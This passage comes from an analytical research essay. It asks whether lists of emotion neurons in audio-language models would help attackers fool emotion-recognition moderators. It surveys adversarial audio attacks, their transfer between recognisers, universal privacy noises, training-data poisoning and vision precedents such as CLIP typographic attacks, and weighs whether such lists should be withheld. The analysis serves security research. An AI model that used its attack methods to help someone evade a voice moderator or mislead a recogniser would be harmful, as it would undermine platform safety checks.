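The share was 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.43 in Audio Flamingo 3, 0.52 in Kimi-Audio and 0.59 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. The low value for Qwen2.5-Omni is consistent with its poor response to fusion, but with only four models this could be a coincidence. MiniCPM-o-4.5, which has the highest share, gained little under deactivation.

These shares are rough. Zhao and colleagues computed them for the neurons that rank highest on the pooled data, which favours neurons with a strong common effect. Their noise estimate biases the shares in the other direction. It treats every position in a recording as a separate observation, although neighbouring positions come from the same voice and sentence. The real noise is probably larger, and some of what they count as language-specific may be noise.

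Neutral and fear have the highest average shares, at 0.52 and 0.50, even though interventions on these two emotions have weak effects. Anger and sadness are both at 0.43, and happiness is at 0.41. The share describes when neurons fire, while the interventions measure changes in answers, and a bias towards neutral or low accuracy on fear can mask those changes.

The meaning of "language-specific" is also uncertain, because each language has only one collection. The English clips, for example, come from podcasts, whereas the Italian ones are simulated emotional speech. A difference between them could come from the language, the speakers, the equipment or the acting. Zhao and colleagues found that recording style (acted or natural) predicted how similarly the neurons fired at least as well as language relatedness did. The January results are consistent with this, since transfer was uneven even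 between collections in one language. To separate the effects of language and acting, researchers would have to repeat the search with both acted and natural recordings in the same language.

Evidence from text is similarly mixed. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) trained XLM-R, a multilingual text model, to classify emotions in English sentences, then recorded its units on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian text. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units responded strongly to an emotion in all four languages, and 35% did so in only one. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as showing that emotion neurons often fail to generalise. But Singh and colleagues also report correlations of 0.77 to 0.94 between some pairs of languages in how units respond to emotions, and they emphasise that the model has both shared and language-specific units. They did not alter any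 units, so their results do not show which ones affect the model's answers.

### Voices and faces

A harder test is whether the neurons work across different kinds of input. In their speech-and-faces paper, Zhao and colleagues searched for neurons twice in each of three models, once with podcast clips and once with photographs of faces, using 100 correctly recognised examples per emotion each time. Then they deactivated the speech neurons while the model judged faces, and the face neurons while it judged speech. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the emotion whose neurons were deactivated.

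| Model | Task | Neurons from the same kind of input | Neurons from the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Faces | −25.80 | −18.07 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Speech | −14.94 | −8.54 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Faces | −10.33 | −5.33 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Speech | −5.34 | −4.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Faces | −10.40 | −7.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Speech | −11.73 | −7.33 |

The borrowed neurons had about 50% to 80% of the effect of the model's own neurons for the task. Average accuracy on the other emotions changed by at most 1.1 points. Steering also transferred between speech and faces. In Gemma-4-12B, amplifying the speech neurons raised recognition of the matching emotion in faces by 6.93 points, and amplifying the face neurons raised it in speech by 4.00 points.

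Intervening on Gemma-4-12B's speech neurons lowers its accuracy on faces by more percentage points than intervening on its face neurons lowers its accuracy on speech, mostly because the model starts out better at faces. It recognises the emotion in 60.47% of the faces and 35.87% of the speech clips, while guessing would score 20% on either. The speech neuron intervention removes about 45% of the model's lead over guessing on faces, and the face neuron intervention removes about 54% of its lead on speech.

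A photograph has no pitch and no words, so the face neurons cannot have been selected for responding to a raised voice or to angry vocabulary. Some of what the models use to judge emotion in speech must therefore be fairly abstract. It may represent the emotion itself or, as the previous section discussed, the choice of an answer. The face and speech sets share few neurons, though they overlap more for the same emotion than for different emotions.

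### Transfer to a different model

All three studies changed a model's answers using neurons found in that same model. They varied the recordings, the language or the kind of input, but kept the weights fixed. The warning's third premise concerns a deployed system that an attacker cannot inspect, and such a system will usually have different weights.

A neuron's number doesn't identify its role across independently trained models, because nothing in training ties the two together. If an engineer swapped two gates in a layer, along with their input and output weights, the model would give exactly the same answers, but the two neurons would have exchanged numbers. So if gate 412 in some layer responds to anger in one model, gate 412 in another could do anything. Zhao and colleagues report similar effects in four LALMs, but they searched for the neurons separately in each model.

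A system built by further training a public model may be an exception. Light training may leave many neurons in their original roles, so the neuron numbers from the public model could still be useful. An attacker would have to know or guess which public model the operator started from, and the papers on emotion neurons do not test whether the neurons keep their roles after such training.

No published work appears to match individual emotion neurons between speech models. The nearest research compares emotion directions, rather than single neurons, in models of text and images. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted directions for 21 emotions from text models in six families and recorded how close together the emotions lie in each model. These patterns were similar across five of the families, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. But the similarity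 depends on extracting the directions in the same way. When Jeong varied the settings of a different extraction method within a single model, the correlation fell to between 0.02 and 0.03.

Two models can have the same pattern of similarities among emotions and still represent those emotions in unrelated directions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rotation could align the emotion directions of two vision-language models, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL. Before rotation, directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity near zero, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. After a rotation was fitted on five emotions, similarity for the sixth averaged 0.31, while random directions stayed near zero.

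Xing and colleagues did not even need emotional material to map emotion directions from one model to the other. They showed both models the same everyday photographs and learned the mapping from the resulting activations. The average similarity was 0.47 with everyday photographs and 0.70 with neutral faces. They report that the mapped directions also steered the second model's judgments. Knowledge of how one model represents emotion can therefore carry over to another, at least for images.

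Learning such a mapping requires activations from both models, and an attacker with only black-box access to a moderator does not have the moderator's activations. That attacker can submit only audio, so the altered recording itself has to transfer. An attacker who can see inside the second model could learn the mapping, but it carries over a direction, which may be spread across many units, and does not produce a list of that model's emotion neurons. It is simpler for this attacker to repeat the neuron search in the second model.

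## How easily altered audio misleads emotion recognisers

Researchers fooled emotion recognisers with altered audio, and reused that audio against other recognisers, years before anyone looked for emotion neurons. Their results are the baseline for judging the warning's second premise, that knowing the neurons helps an attacker.

*A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) describes an early example from 2017, in which Gong and Poellabauer slightly changed the waveforms of IEMOCAP clips. The changes raised the error rates of two binary recognisers from 16% to 48% and from 15% to 42.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Alterations made for one of the recognisers also misled the other.

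### What attackers need and what they keep small

An attacker wants the smallest change that works, but there are several ways to measure its size. Suppose the changes to four values in a recording are 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4. The L2 norm is the overall distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The L0 norm is the number of changed values, 2. An alteration can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, a loud click changes very few values, but it changes them by a lot, and anyone can hear it.

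White-box methods use gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each input value affects the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every value once, by the same amount, in the direction that raises the error. The basic iterative method (BIM) does this in many smaller steps. DeepFool is designed to find the smallest overall change that produces a different label. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only the values that most affect the model's output. The Carlini and Wagner method (C&W) uses a single optimisation both to keep the change small and to make the model err.

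Black-box methods replace gradients with trial and error. PixelAttack randomly changes a few values and keeps the changes that most reduce the model's confidence in the right label, so the attacker has to see the model's scores. BoundaryAttack needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from a heavily altered input that the model already gets wrong, then shrinks the alteration while the model still gets it wrong. Both methods require many queries to the target model, which an attacker can avoid by relying on attacks transferring from a substitute model.

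*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) examines a different approach, in which the attacker plants synthetic speech in the recogniser's training data. This requires access to the training process.

### Seven attacks on one design

Facchinetti and colleagues tried all seven methods on one recogniser design, a CNN-LSTM, which they trained separately on acted German, Italian and English speech (EmoDB, EMOVO and RAVDESS). Its convolutional layers detect local patterns in a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment, and a recurrent layer tracks how those patterns develop. Each three-second clip became a grid of 128 frequency bands by 261 time steps, or 33,408 values. All the attacks were untargeted. The table shows the remaining accuracy, in per cent, under each method's most damaging settings.

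| Attack | Access | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| FGSM | White-box | 10.9 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| BIM | White-box | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| DeepFool | White-box | 6.1 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| JSMA | White-box | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| C&W | White-box | 6.9 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| PixelAttack | Black-box | 54.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 |
| BoundaryAttack | Black-box | 4.5 | 7.6 | 20.4 |

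Every white-box attack pushed accuracy well below the 20% expected from random guessing. PixelAttack altered only a few of the 33,408 values yet cut accuracy to about a third in Italian and English. In German, BoundaryAttack beat every white-box method except JSMA, although it uses only the recogniser's labels.

Some of these alterations were large. Facchinetti and colleagues rescaled the spectrograms so that one unit is roughly one standard deviation. DeepFool changed each value by 1.1 to 1.9 units on average, and BoundaryAttack by 0.76 in German and 1.31 in English. Changes that large overwrite much of the original signal, so the recogniser's failure is unsurprising. The results for JSMA and C&W are more worrying, because JSMA changed values by only 0.002 to 0.003 units on average and C&W by 0.027 to 0.053.

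Language made little difference. Averaged over the five white-box attacks, accuracy fell to between 6% and 7% in all three languages. Facchinetti and colleagues see signs that English is the most vulnerable and Italian the most resistant, but the collections also differ in size, actors and which five emotions they contain, so the small gaps could have other causes. The evidence for a gender difference is even weaker. White-box attacks did more damage to male speech in 9 of 15 comparisons, but if each comparison were equally likely to go either way, there would still be about a 30% chance of getting at least 9.

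A bigger limitation for moderation is that Facchinetti and colleagues removed anger from all three collections, partly to balance the number of clips per emotion, so their results leave out the emotion a moderator would most likely look for. The accuracies before the attacks are probably inflated, too. Test clips could come from the same speakers as the training clips, and the researchers appear to have made pitch-shifted and time-stretched copies of every clip before dividing the data, so versions of one recording may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

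### From spectrogram to sound

These attacks changed spectrograms, but someone who uploads a recording supplies a waveform. Turning an altered spectrogram back into sound is difficult because this kind of spectrogram discards part of the signal, which software then has to estimate. Neighbouring time steps also overlap, so each moment of sound affects more than one column of the grid. A grid with a single changed value may correspond to no possible sound, and the nearest real sound will spread the change over other values. Attacks that depend on a few exact values, such as PixelAttack and JSMA, could be weakened most. Facchinetti and colleagues converted some altered spectrograms into audio and report that a listener can usually spot them by a drop in volume.

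Testa, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion*. They applied FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which is closely related to BIM, to the acoustic features that a recogniser computes from sound. Both methods fooled the recogniser on more than 90% of clips, but once the features were converted back into audio, the speech was too garbled for software to transcribe correctly. Testa and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the transcript survived, so both methods scored zero. That is a sensible test for moderation too, since a person who wants to insult someone over voice chat needs the words to be understood.

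An attacker can avoid the conversion by altering the waveform directly. Gong and Poellabauer did this with changes that Facchinetti and colleagues describe as smaller and more effective than changes to acoustic features. The 2024 evaluation is therefore weak in the realism of its attacks, and recognisers may be just as easy to fool with real audio.

### Moving altered audio to another recogniser

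Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on waveforms in *STAA-Net*, using four recognisers. Two were small networks, Emo18 and Zhao19, with about a million parameters each. The other two were plain classifiers of the kind an operator might well deploy, built on the speech encoders wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. These encoders have about 90 million parameters each and learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech before further training on emotion.

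Chang and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces an alteration for each recording it receives, to mislead one recogniser (the source). They then gave the altered recordings to the other three recognisers. For comparison, they used a version of PGD, which uses the source's gradients to calculate a separate alteration for each recording. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on DEMoS, a collection of Italian speech with seven emotions.

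| Method | Source | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Emo18 | 67.8 | 52.7 | 27.7 | 12.6 |
| Generator | Emo18 | 78.5 | 53.6 | 41.3 | 28.4 |
| PGD | wav2vec 2.0 | 74.2 | 65.1 | 99.1 | 33.6 |
| Generator | wav2vec 2.0 | 78.1 | 82.4 | 76.1 | 52.1 |

PGD fooled wav2vec 2.0 almost every time when it could use that model's gradients, but the same recordings fooled WavLM only a third of the time. The generator fooled wav2vec 2.0 less often than PGD did but fooled WavLM more often, probably because it had to learn changes that work for many recordings. The pattern was similar on English speech from IEMOCAP, where alterations built on wav2vec 2.0 fooled WavLM 35.7% of the time with PGD and 45.6% with the generator.

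These rates evidently exclude mistakes the recognisers already made on unaltered audio. One comparison method, which alters a single value per recording, scored 0.00% against Emo18, although Emo18 mislabels about a fifth of unaltered test clips. Low rates are still suspect, because in one variant of the experiment the generator produced alterations consisting entirely of zeros, yet the reported success rate on the two small recognisers was about 13%. Chang and colleagues also did not compare their method with random noise of equal loudness, so part of the transfer may be due to ordinary sensitivity to noise.

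Their measure of audibility is also weak. It compares the loudest point of the speech with the loudest point of the alteration. On DEMoS, the ratio was about 17 decibels, so the alteration peaked at roughly a seventh of the speech's peak amplitude. They regard this as imperceptible, citing earlier work, but they report no listening test, and a peak that high could well be audible in the pauses between words.

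Audio attacks do not always transfer from one model to another. In *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement* (2022), alterations made for one model that cleans up noisy speech also harmed a second model, but those made for the second had almost no effect on the first. The results for emotion recognisers support part of the warning's third premise. Altered audio can fool a recogniser the attacker has never inspected, often enough to matter but far from reliably.

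### Hiding emotions from a smart speaker

The same technique can also help people who do not want a company to infer their feelings from their voices. Testa and colleagues designed a noise that plays while someone talks to a smart speaker, hiding their emotion but leaving the command intelligible. They assumed no access to the company's recogniser or its outputs.

The noise consists of three tones within the frequency range of speech. Testa and colleagues found it with a program that generated many combinations of tones, scored each against a substitute recogniser and built new combinations from the best. Any combination that spoiled a transcript scored zero. The resulting noise is universal in the sense that it works for sentences nobody has recorded yet, so nothing needs to be calculated while the person speaks. However, noises developed without any speech from the intended users failed,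 and the researchers had to adapt them with samples of those users' voices.

Testa and colleagues then tried the noise on seven recognisers that they had not used to design it. They counted only clips that each recogniser had labelled correctly before the noise was added, and the transcript had to be correct afterwards. The noise succeeded on 67% to 85% of clips with six of the recognisers, but on only 30% with the seventh, which used wav2vec. Chang and colleagues likewise found the large encoders harder to fool with alterations built on a small model. An attacker who prepares audio on a simple recogniser should therefore expect less success against a modern one. Both results come from acted speech, and the test clips in the smart speaker study came from two actresses.

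### Loudspeakers, calls and live speech

Sound that travels through a room picks up echoes and background noise, which can stop a carefully calculated alteration from working. In 2022, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* still listed attacks played over the air as an open research problem. Testa and colleagues tested their noise under these conditions with an Amazon Echo and an Echo Dot. One loudspeaker played the recorded speech, and a second, touching the device, played the noise.

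At about 30 centimetres, the noise hid the emotion in 81% of clips on both devices, and at 2.7 metres it still did so in 71% of clips on the Echo Dot. Amazon's transcripts contained errors in only 1% to 2% of words. The loudest noise measured 50 decibels in a room with a background level of 46, and only one of 19 surveyed students called the noise somewhat distracting. The setup was favourable, though, because the noise could also reach the microphones as vibration through the casing. Testa and colleagues downloaded the recordings and assessed the emotion themselves, so the experiment does not show whether the noise would fool any recogniser that Amazon might run.

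People trying to evade a moderator often have an easier task, because they can upload a finished file or process their voice on their own computer before it enters a chat, without using a loudspeaker. The alteration then has to survive the platform's compression, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020) used a small device to add a universal noise to calls over Skype, Zoom, Slack and Google Meet. They consider it a feasible way to stop an eavesdropper's software from detecting the topic of a conversation. Detecting a topic depends on the words, however, so the result may not hold for emotion.

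Live speech is also difficult for attacks that calculate a new alteration for each recording, because the speaker has moved on to other sounds by the time the calculation ends. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, which attacks speech recognition, avoids this by predicting which alteration will work best a moment later. The generator in *STAA-Net* takes only 0.01 seconds, but in the experiments it received each recording whole, which is impossible while someone is still talking. A universal noise avoids the problem. When a small computer started the noise automatically on hearing "Alexa", the delay averaged 0.15 seconds, and the success rate fell only from 76% to 74%.

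Simpler methods may be enough for some purposes. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) reports that changing pitch and tempo with ordinary phone apps consistently defeated the emotion recognisers tested. However, listeners can hear the edits. Heavier processing can also make the words harder to recognise. In *Emotionless* (2019), converting emotional speech to a neutral tone lowered emotion recognition accuracy by 96%, but speech recognition software then got 35% of the words wrong on average.

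### Any wrong label, or a particular one

Facchinetti, Chang, Testa and their colleagues all count any wrong label as a success in their evaluations. This measure suits someone protecting their privacy, because an advertiser who believes a sad person is happy has learned nothing useful. It may also suit someone evading a moderator that acts only on anger.

A noise that plays over everything a person says is riskier for them because it also affects calm speech. With one recogniser in the smart speaker study, "angry" and "surprised" made up more than 68% of the wrong labels. With the wav2vec recogniser, "angry" alone made up over a quarter. A speaker who used such a noise to avoid being flagged for anger could therefore be flagged for harmless remarks.

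Making calm speech register as anger, or distress as calm, requires a targeted attack. Indirect evidence suggests this is possible with white-box access. JSMA picks a wrong label and changes input values until the model outputs it, and it made the CNN-LSTM misclassify about 98% of clips. But Facchinetti and colleagues report only whether the final label was wrong, not whether it was the one chosen, and they altered spectrograms rather than sound. A targeted attack that worked on real audio, against a recogniser the attacker had not seen, would be much more alarming, but none of these studies demonstrates one.

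### Audio-language models

Research on attacks against large audio language models (LALMs) appears to have tested emotion recognition little, and tests of small, deliberate changes to the sound that target emotion judgments are hard to find. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists resistance to deliberate manipulation as one of four kinds of robustness, alongside stability under noise, under changes of prompt and over long recordings. Researchers have tested this resistance on other tasks. In *SARA* (2026), which tests LALMs as detectors of faked speech, attacks on the wording misled Google's gemma-3n-E4B every time with one voice profile, but Qwen2-Audio only about 26% of the time. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) covers cruder disturbances, including white noise, stretches of silence and a synthesised voice that speaks a wrong answer inside the recording.

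LALMs are probably vulnerable too, since they also depend on a speech encoder, but it is less clear how their emotion labels would change. LALMs rely heavily on the words, so an alteration that disturbs only the vocal cues might not change the answer "angry" when the words are angry too. An alteration that garbles everything the encoder passes on could change the answer more easily, but probably not to the label the attacker wants. Chang and colleagues transferred audio only between recognisers trained solely for emotion, so it remains to be tested whether the same recordings would mislead an LALM with a Whisper-derived encoder, such as Qwen2.5-Omni.

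## What neuron knowledge adds for an attacker

Zhao and colleagues altered gates inside a running model, which someone who submits audio to a moderator cannot do. The warning's second premise holds only if knowing which neurons respond to anger helps that person make a sound that changes the model's output.

No published attack appears to use emotion-sensitive neurons in this way. Recent work on attacking emotion recognisers uses other methods, such as the corrupted training data in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*. This absence is weak evidence against the premise, since the first study of such neurons in LALMs appeared only in January 2026. For now, the case for it depends on theory, experiments with text and image models, and a few older attacks on vision systems.

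### From a gate to a sound

Setting a gate to zero leaves everything before it in the model unchanged, but altering the audio changes the encoder's output and, through it, the input to every decoder layer. An alteration that suppresses the anger gates will therefore change many other gates too.

A rough count shows how little control the attacker has over the gate values. A three-second clip sampled 16,000 times per second contains 48,000 amplitude values. The decoder of Qwen2.5-Omni has roughly half a million gates, each with a new value at every position in the sequence. Most combinations of gate values, even at a single position, therefore cannot come from any three-second clip, let alone one that still sounds like the original speech. There are only a few thousand anger neurons, but over the dozens of positions that such a clip occupies, they also have more values than the attacker can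 set.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a related result for text models. They studied steering that adds a fixed vector to a model's internal values, and asked whether a prompt alone could produce the same values. Each prompt produces one point in a continuous space. The possible prompts are countable, so their points fill none of the space's volume, and a steered point would have to land exactly on one of them. They prove that this has probability zero for random vectors and for vectors made in the usual way, by subtracting the average internal values for one group of prompts from the average for another. A vector chosen to force a match at one token fails to match at the next.

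They also looked for matches in three small models, with two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from ordinary internal values failed at the first token when the values were steered. When they instead chose the nearest available token at each position, they usually got back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

But an attacker doesn't need an exact match, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work. Near matches are probably easier to find with audio than with text, because an attacker can change thousands of values in a waveform by tiny amounts but has to swap whole tokens in text. The proof also concerns added vectors, whereas the emotion-neuron studies multiply gates or set them to zero. So the theorem does not rule out a sound that has much the same effect as deactivating the anger neurons.

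The attacker may not need that effect. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues put a growing number of worked examples into a Llama model's prompt. With enough examples, the model began to behave much as it did under steering, but its internal values moved further from the steered ones. The same behaviour can apparently arise in more than one way. A model can also resist input attacks without resisting steering. One Llama model, hardened by adversarial training, withstood a simple text attack on all 572 test prompts, but steering succeeded on 91% of them.

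Large effects from deactivating emotion neurons are therefore poor evidence that a recording could have similar effects on emotion recognition. A recording can also mislead a recogniser without imitating any deactivation, as attackers showed long before anyone had identified emotion neurons.

### Three kinds of access

A neuron list is most clearly useful to someone who controls the model itself, such as an employee of the operator or a supplier who tampers with the model file, because they can use it directly. They could also simply overwrite the model's answers, so the list's main advantage is stealth. Going by the January figures for Qwen2.5-Omni, deactivating one emotion's neurons would lower average accuracy over five equally common emotions by only about 1.3 points, which a routine check of overall accuracy could easily miss. An ordinary user of a voice platform does not have this access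 to the model.

A skilled outsider is more likely to have the weights of a *similar* open model. They can use that model to prepare altered recordings, then try them on the moderator. Everything below about gradients applies to this attacker, and more strongly if the operator runs the open model unchanged.

An attacker who sees only the moderator's outputs cannot read or alter its gates. A list of gates from another model doesn't help either, because gate numbers don't correspond across independently trained models. The attacker could use a description of the sounds that influence the moderator, but the emotion-neuron studies identify each neuron only by its layer, number and emotion. Learning that anger neurons fire more for angry speech doesn't help an attacker who already knows what anger sounds like.

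### What gradients already include

A white-box attacker can calculate how the model's score for "anger", *s*, responds to each amplitude value *x*ⱼ in the recording. For the gates *g*ᵢ in one layer, the chain rule gives

∂*s*/∂*x*ⱼ = Σ (∂*s*/∂*g*ᵢ) × (∂*g*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ) + the effect of routes that bypass these gates

The sum includes every gate in the layer, labelled as an emotion neuron or not. Each gate's contribution depends on how much the gate affects the score and how much changes to the sound can affect the gate. A list of emotion neurons gives neither quantity, because the selectors rank gates by how often they fire.

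In an invented example with three gates, an attacker finds a small change that lowers a known anger gate and expects the anger score to fall.

| Invented gate | On the anger list | Change in the gate | Effect on score per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | −0.10 | 2.0 | −0.20 |
| B | No | +0.60 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| C | No | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The anger gate falls as planned, but the score rises by 0.05 because the same alteration raises gate B. Someone watching only the list would think the alteration was working. The gradient includes all three contributions, so it would point the other way.

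The list also saves little computing time here, because one backward pass gives the gradient for the whole waveform, and restricting it to 0.5% of the gates barely shortens that pass. An attack aimed only at the listed neurons would also ignore everything else that supports the model's judgment, which was a good deal in all three models of the January study. A neuron list therefore adds very little for an attacker who has the target's weights and wants to change one answer.

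### Where a list might still help

The most interesting potential use of neuron knowledge is to make altered recordings work on a second model, where they often fail. A gradient attack exploits anything that changes the attacked model's output, including accidents of training that other models do not share. An alteration aimed at the model's representation of anger might transfer better if other models represent anger in a similar way. This is plausible because Xing and colleagues transferred emotion directions between two vision-language models with ordinary photographs.

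Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a reason for doubt. They compare altering a model's input with altering its internal representation. In their simplest case, a network computes its output as *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is the representation and *w* a list of weights. A second network rotates the representation and rotates the weights to match, so it gives the same output for every input. Any altered input then does exactly the same damage to both networks. An alteration added to the representation does not, because the second network's weights point in a different direction. For the most damaging alteration of a given size,

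damage to the second network / damage to the first = cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated version. In a space with many dimensions, a random rotation leaves this angle close to 90 degrees. With 1,000 dimensions, the damage to the second network averages about 2.5% of the damage to the first, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

They found a similar pattern in ten image classifiers with the same design and training images but different random starting values. Changes to the pixels transferred well between classifiers, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not, although a few made in the earliest layer they tested transferred partially.

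A list of gates is specific to one model's representation, so it should transfer badly. But a recording made using the list is an input, which could transfer, though this theory gives no reason to expect it to transfer better than a recording made without the list. Researchers could test this by preparing two equally loud sets of altered recordings on one open LALM, one aimed at the answer and the other at the emotion neurons. A third set, aimed at equally active gates unrelated to emotion, would serve as a control. The test would show that the list improves transfer only if the recordings aimed at emotion neurons fooled unseen models more often than both other sets.

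Neuron knowledge might also make the direction of an error more predictable. A gradient attack can already aim for a chosen label, but the attacker needs to know the question that the model will answer. An operator may ask whether a caller is abusive, in wording that outsiders never see. In a decoder that processes its input from left to right, the question cannot affect the gates at the audio positions if the recording comes first. An alteration that weakens the signs of anger at those positions might therefore work for many questions.

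This seems to be the best argument for the premise, but it has two weak points. An attacker could get a similar result without a list of neurons by preparing the recording against many differently worded questions. Also, neurons that only help to choose an emotion label might not affect the answers to other questions. A fair experiment would compare the two approaches on questions that neither had used in preparation, and record how many answers were wrong and what they were.

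The remaining possibility is that neuron knowledge might shorten the search for an attack. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs must use trial and error, and every attempt takes time and may attract attention. Knowing that some unexpected sound affects the model's judgment would reduce the number of attempts. Researchers could measure the reduction by giving one group a description of what the neurons respond to, giving another group none, and counting the queries each needs to reach the same success rate. Work on vision models suggests that such descriptions can be useful, but that they have to be much richer than the ones available for emotion neurons.

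### Precedents from vision

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a network that recognises scenes. For each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, they searched for a logical formula that matched the parts of images where the unit fired. The best formula for one unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This unit contributed strongly to the classification "swimming hole", so blue water should make that classification less likely. When Mu and Andreas turned the water in a picture blue, the network and several others trained on the same scenes classified it as "grotto" instead.

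Another unit contributed to "clean room" predictions but also fired for ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", but this did not work consistently on other networks. Mu and Andreas suggest that the blue-water error comes from a bias in the shared training data, while the igloo error is a quirk of one model. If so, a neuron description helps an attack transfer only when it identifies something that many models learned from the training data.

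These examples support all three possible gains. Mu and Andreas worked without an automated search, the descriptions suggested which way the answer would move, and one of the errors transferred. But the examples were selected, and the paper gives no success rate. The descriptions are also incomplete. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that this kind of formula fits only a unit's highest activations.

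In a better-known case, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*) found that some neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, respond to an idea in several forms. One fires for both pictures of piggy banks and written dollar signs. According to OpenAI, forcing this neuron to fire could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words could often fool the model too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

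Attackers may not have needed to know about CLIP's neurons to think of typographic attacks. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford proposed these attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, which people could have discovered by showing CLIP pictures with writing on them. The dollar-sign neuron helps to explain the weakness and suggests particular words to try.

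Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) later automated the approach in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. Their method describes each neuron with a short list of phrases. One neuron's list includes a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. Objects that share a neuron might push CLIP towards a wrong answer, and Gandelsman and colleagues used these overlaps to generate misleading images in bulk. They report that CLIP misclassified the images at a significant rate. This is the closest precedent for the warning, because they used knowledge of the neurons directly to make the inputs.

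### What carries over to sound

The architecture of an LALM is no obstacle, because *multimodal neurons* also exist in text models that receive images through an added module, much as an LALM receives audio. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), changing the activity of such neurons removed concepts from the model's image captions. This was also an intervention inside the model, so it does not show how easily an altered image could do the same.

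The vision attacks worked because researchers knew what each neuron responded to in the input, and because some of those responses were surprising. Neither condition holds yet for emotion neurons. An attacker would need to learn, say, that a neuron for "neutral" also fires for the hum of a ventilator, or that an anger neuron depends on a particular kind of distortion. Some tools already describe audio neurons automatically. Zhao and colleagues mention one, Audio Network Dissection, which summarises the clips that activate each unit, but they note that it mainly covers general acoustic concepts. Applying a similar method to emotion neurons is an obvious next step for interpretability research, and it would make the warning considerably more serious.

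Many emotion neurons are also much further from the output than the units Mu and Andreas chose. Those units feed straight into the final scores, so a single weight showed which answer's score each unit raised. With emotion neurons, later layers can amplify, cancel or replace what they contribute. Gandelsman and colleagues saw this in one layer of CLIP. When they replaced the activity of that layer's neurons with average values, accuracy was 52.3%. When they removed only what those neurons contribute through later attention, without letting the rest of the model react, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the gap to self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the loss. A sound that suppressed a few emotion neurons might have little effect for the same reason.

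It is also harder to add a distraction to a recording than to a picture. An igloo can be placed in the corner of a photograph without covering anything important, but an added noise either overlaps with the speech or fills its pauses. Someone trying to evade a moderator may not mind an audible noise as long as listeners can follow the words, but an attacker who wants the recording to pass as untouched can add far less noise.

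An LALM's reliance on words is the closest parallel to CLIP's weakness to handwritten labels. A cheerful phrase can outweigh an angry voice, just as a written label can outweigh the object behind it. Chen and colleagues found this by playing recordings to models and reading their answers, without access to any neurons. In both cases, outsiders could find the weakness that was easiest to exploit.

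### Should researchers withhold neuron lists?

Even if neuron lists helped attackers, keeping them private would achieve little for open models. An attacker must be able to run the model to use its list, and anyone who can run it can repeat the search with about 50 correctly recognised clips per emotion, using the formulas Zhao and colleagues have published. A model that recognises emotions poorly requires more recordings, but not many more for most emotions. At MiniCPM-o-4.5's recall on English podcast clips, getting 50 correct answers would take roughly 360 clips for anger and about 3,750 for fear.

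Withholding the lists of emotion neurons also makes it harder for outside groups to check the results. Defenders could use the lists too, for example to look for signs that someone has tampered with a model.

Caution about publishing neuron lists is still reasonable, because researchers cannot take a list back once others have copied it, and nobody can foresee every use for it. A ready-made list with working code also reduces the effort and expertise an attacker needs, even when the method is public. The multilingual sets drew on recordings in eight languages, so someone with 50 English clips would not reproduce them exactly. A list for an open model may also partly fit products that companies build by lightly retraining that model.

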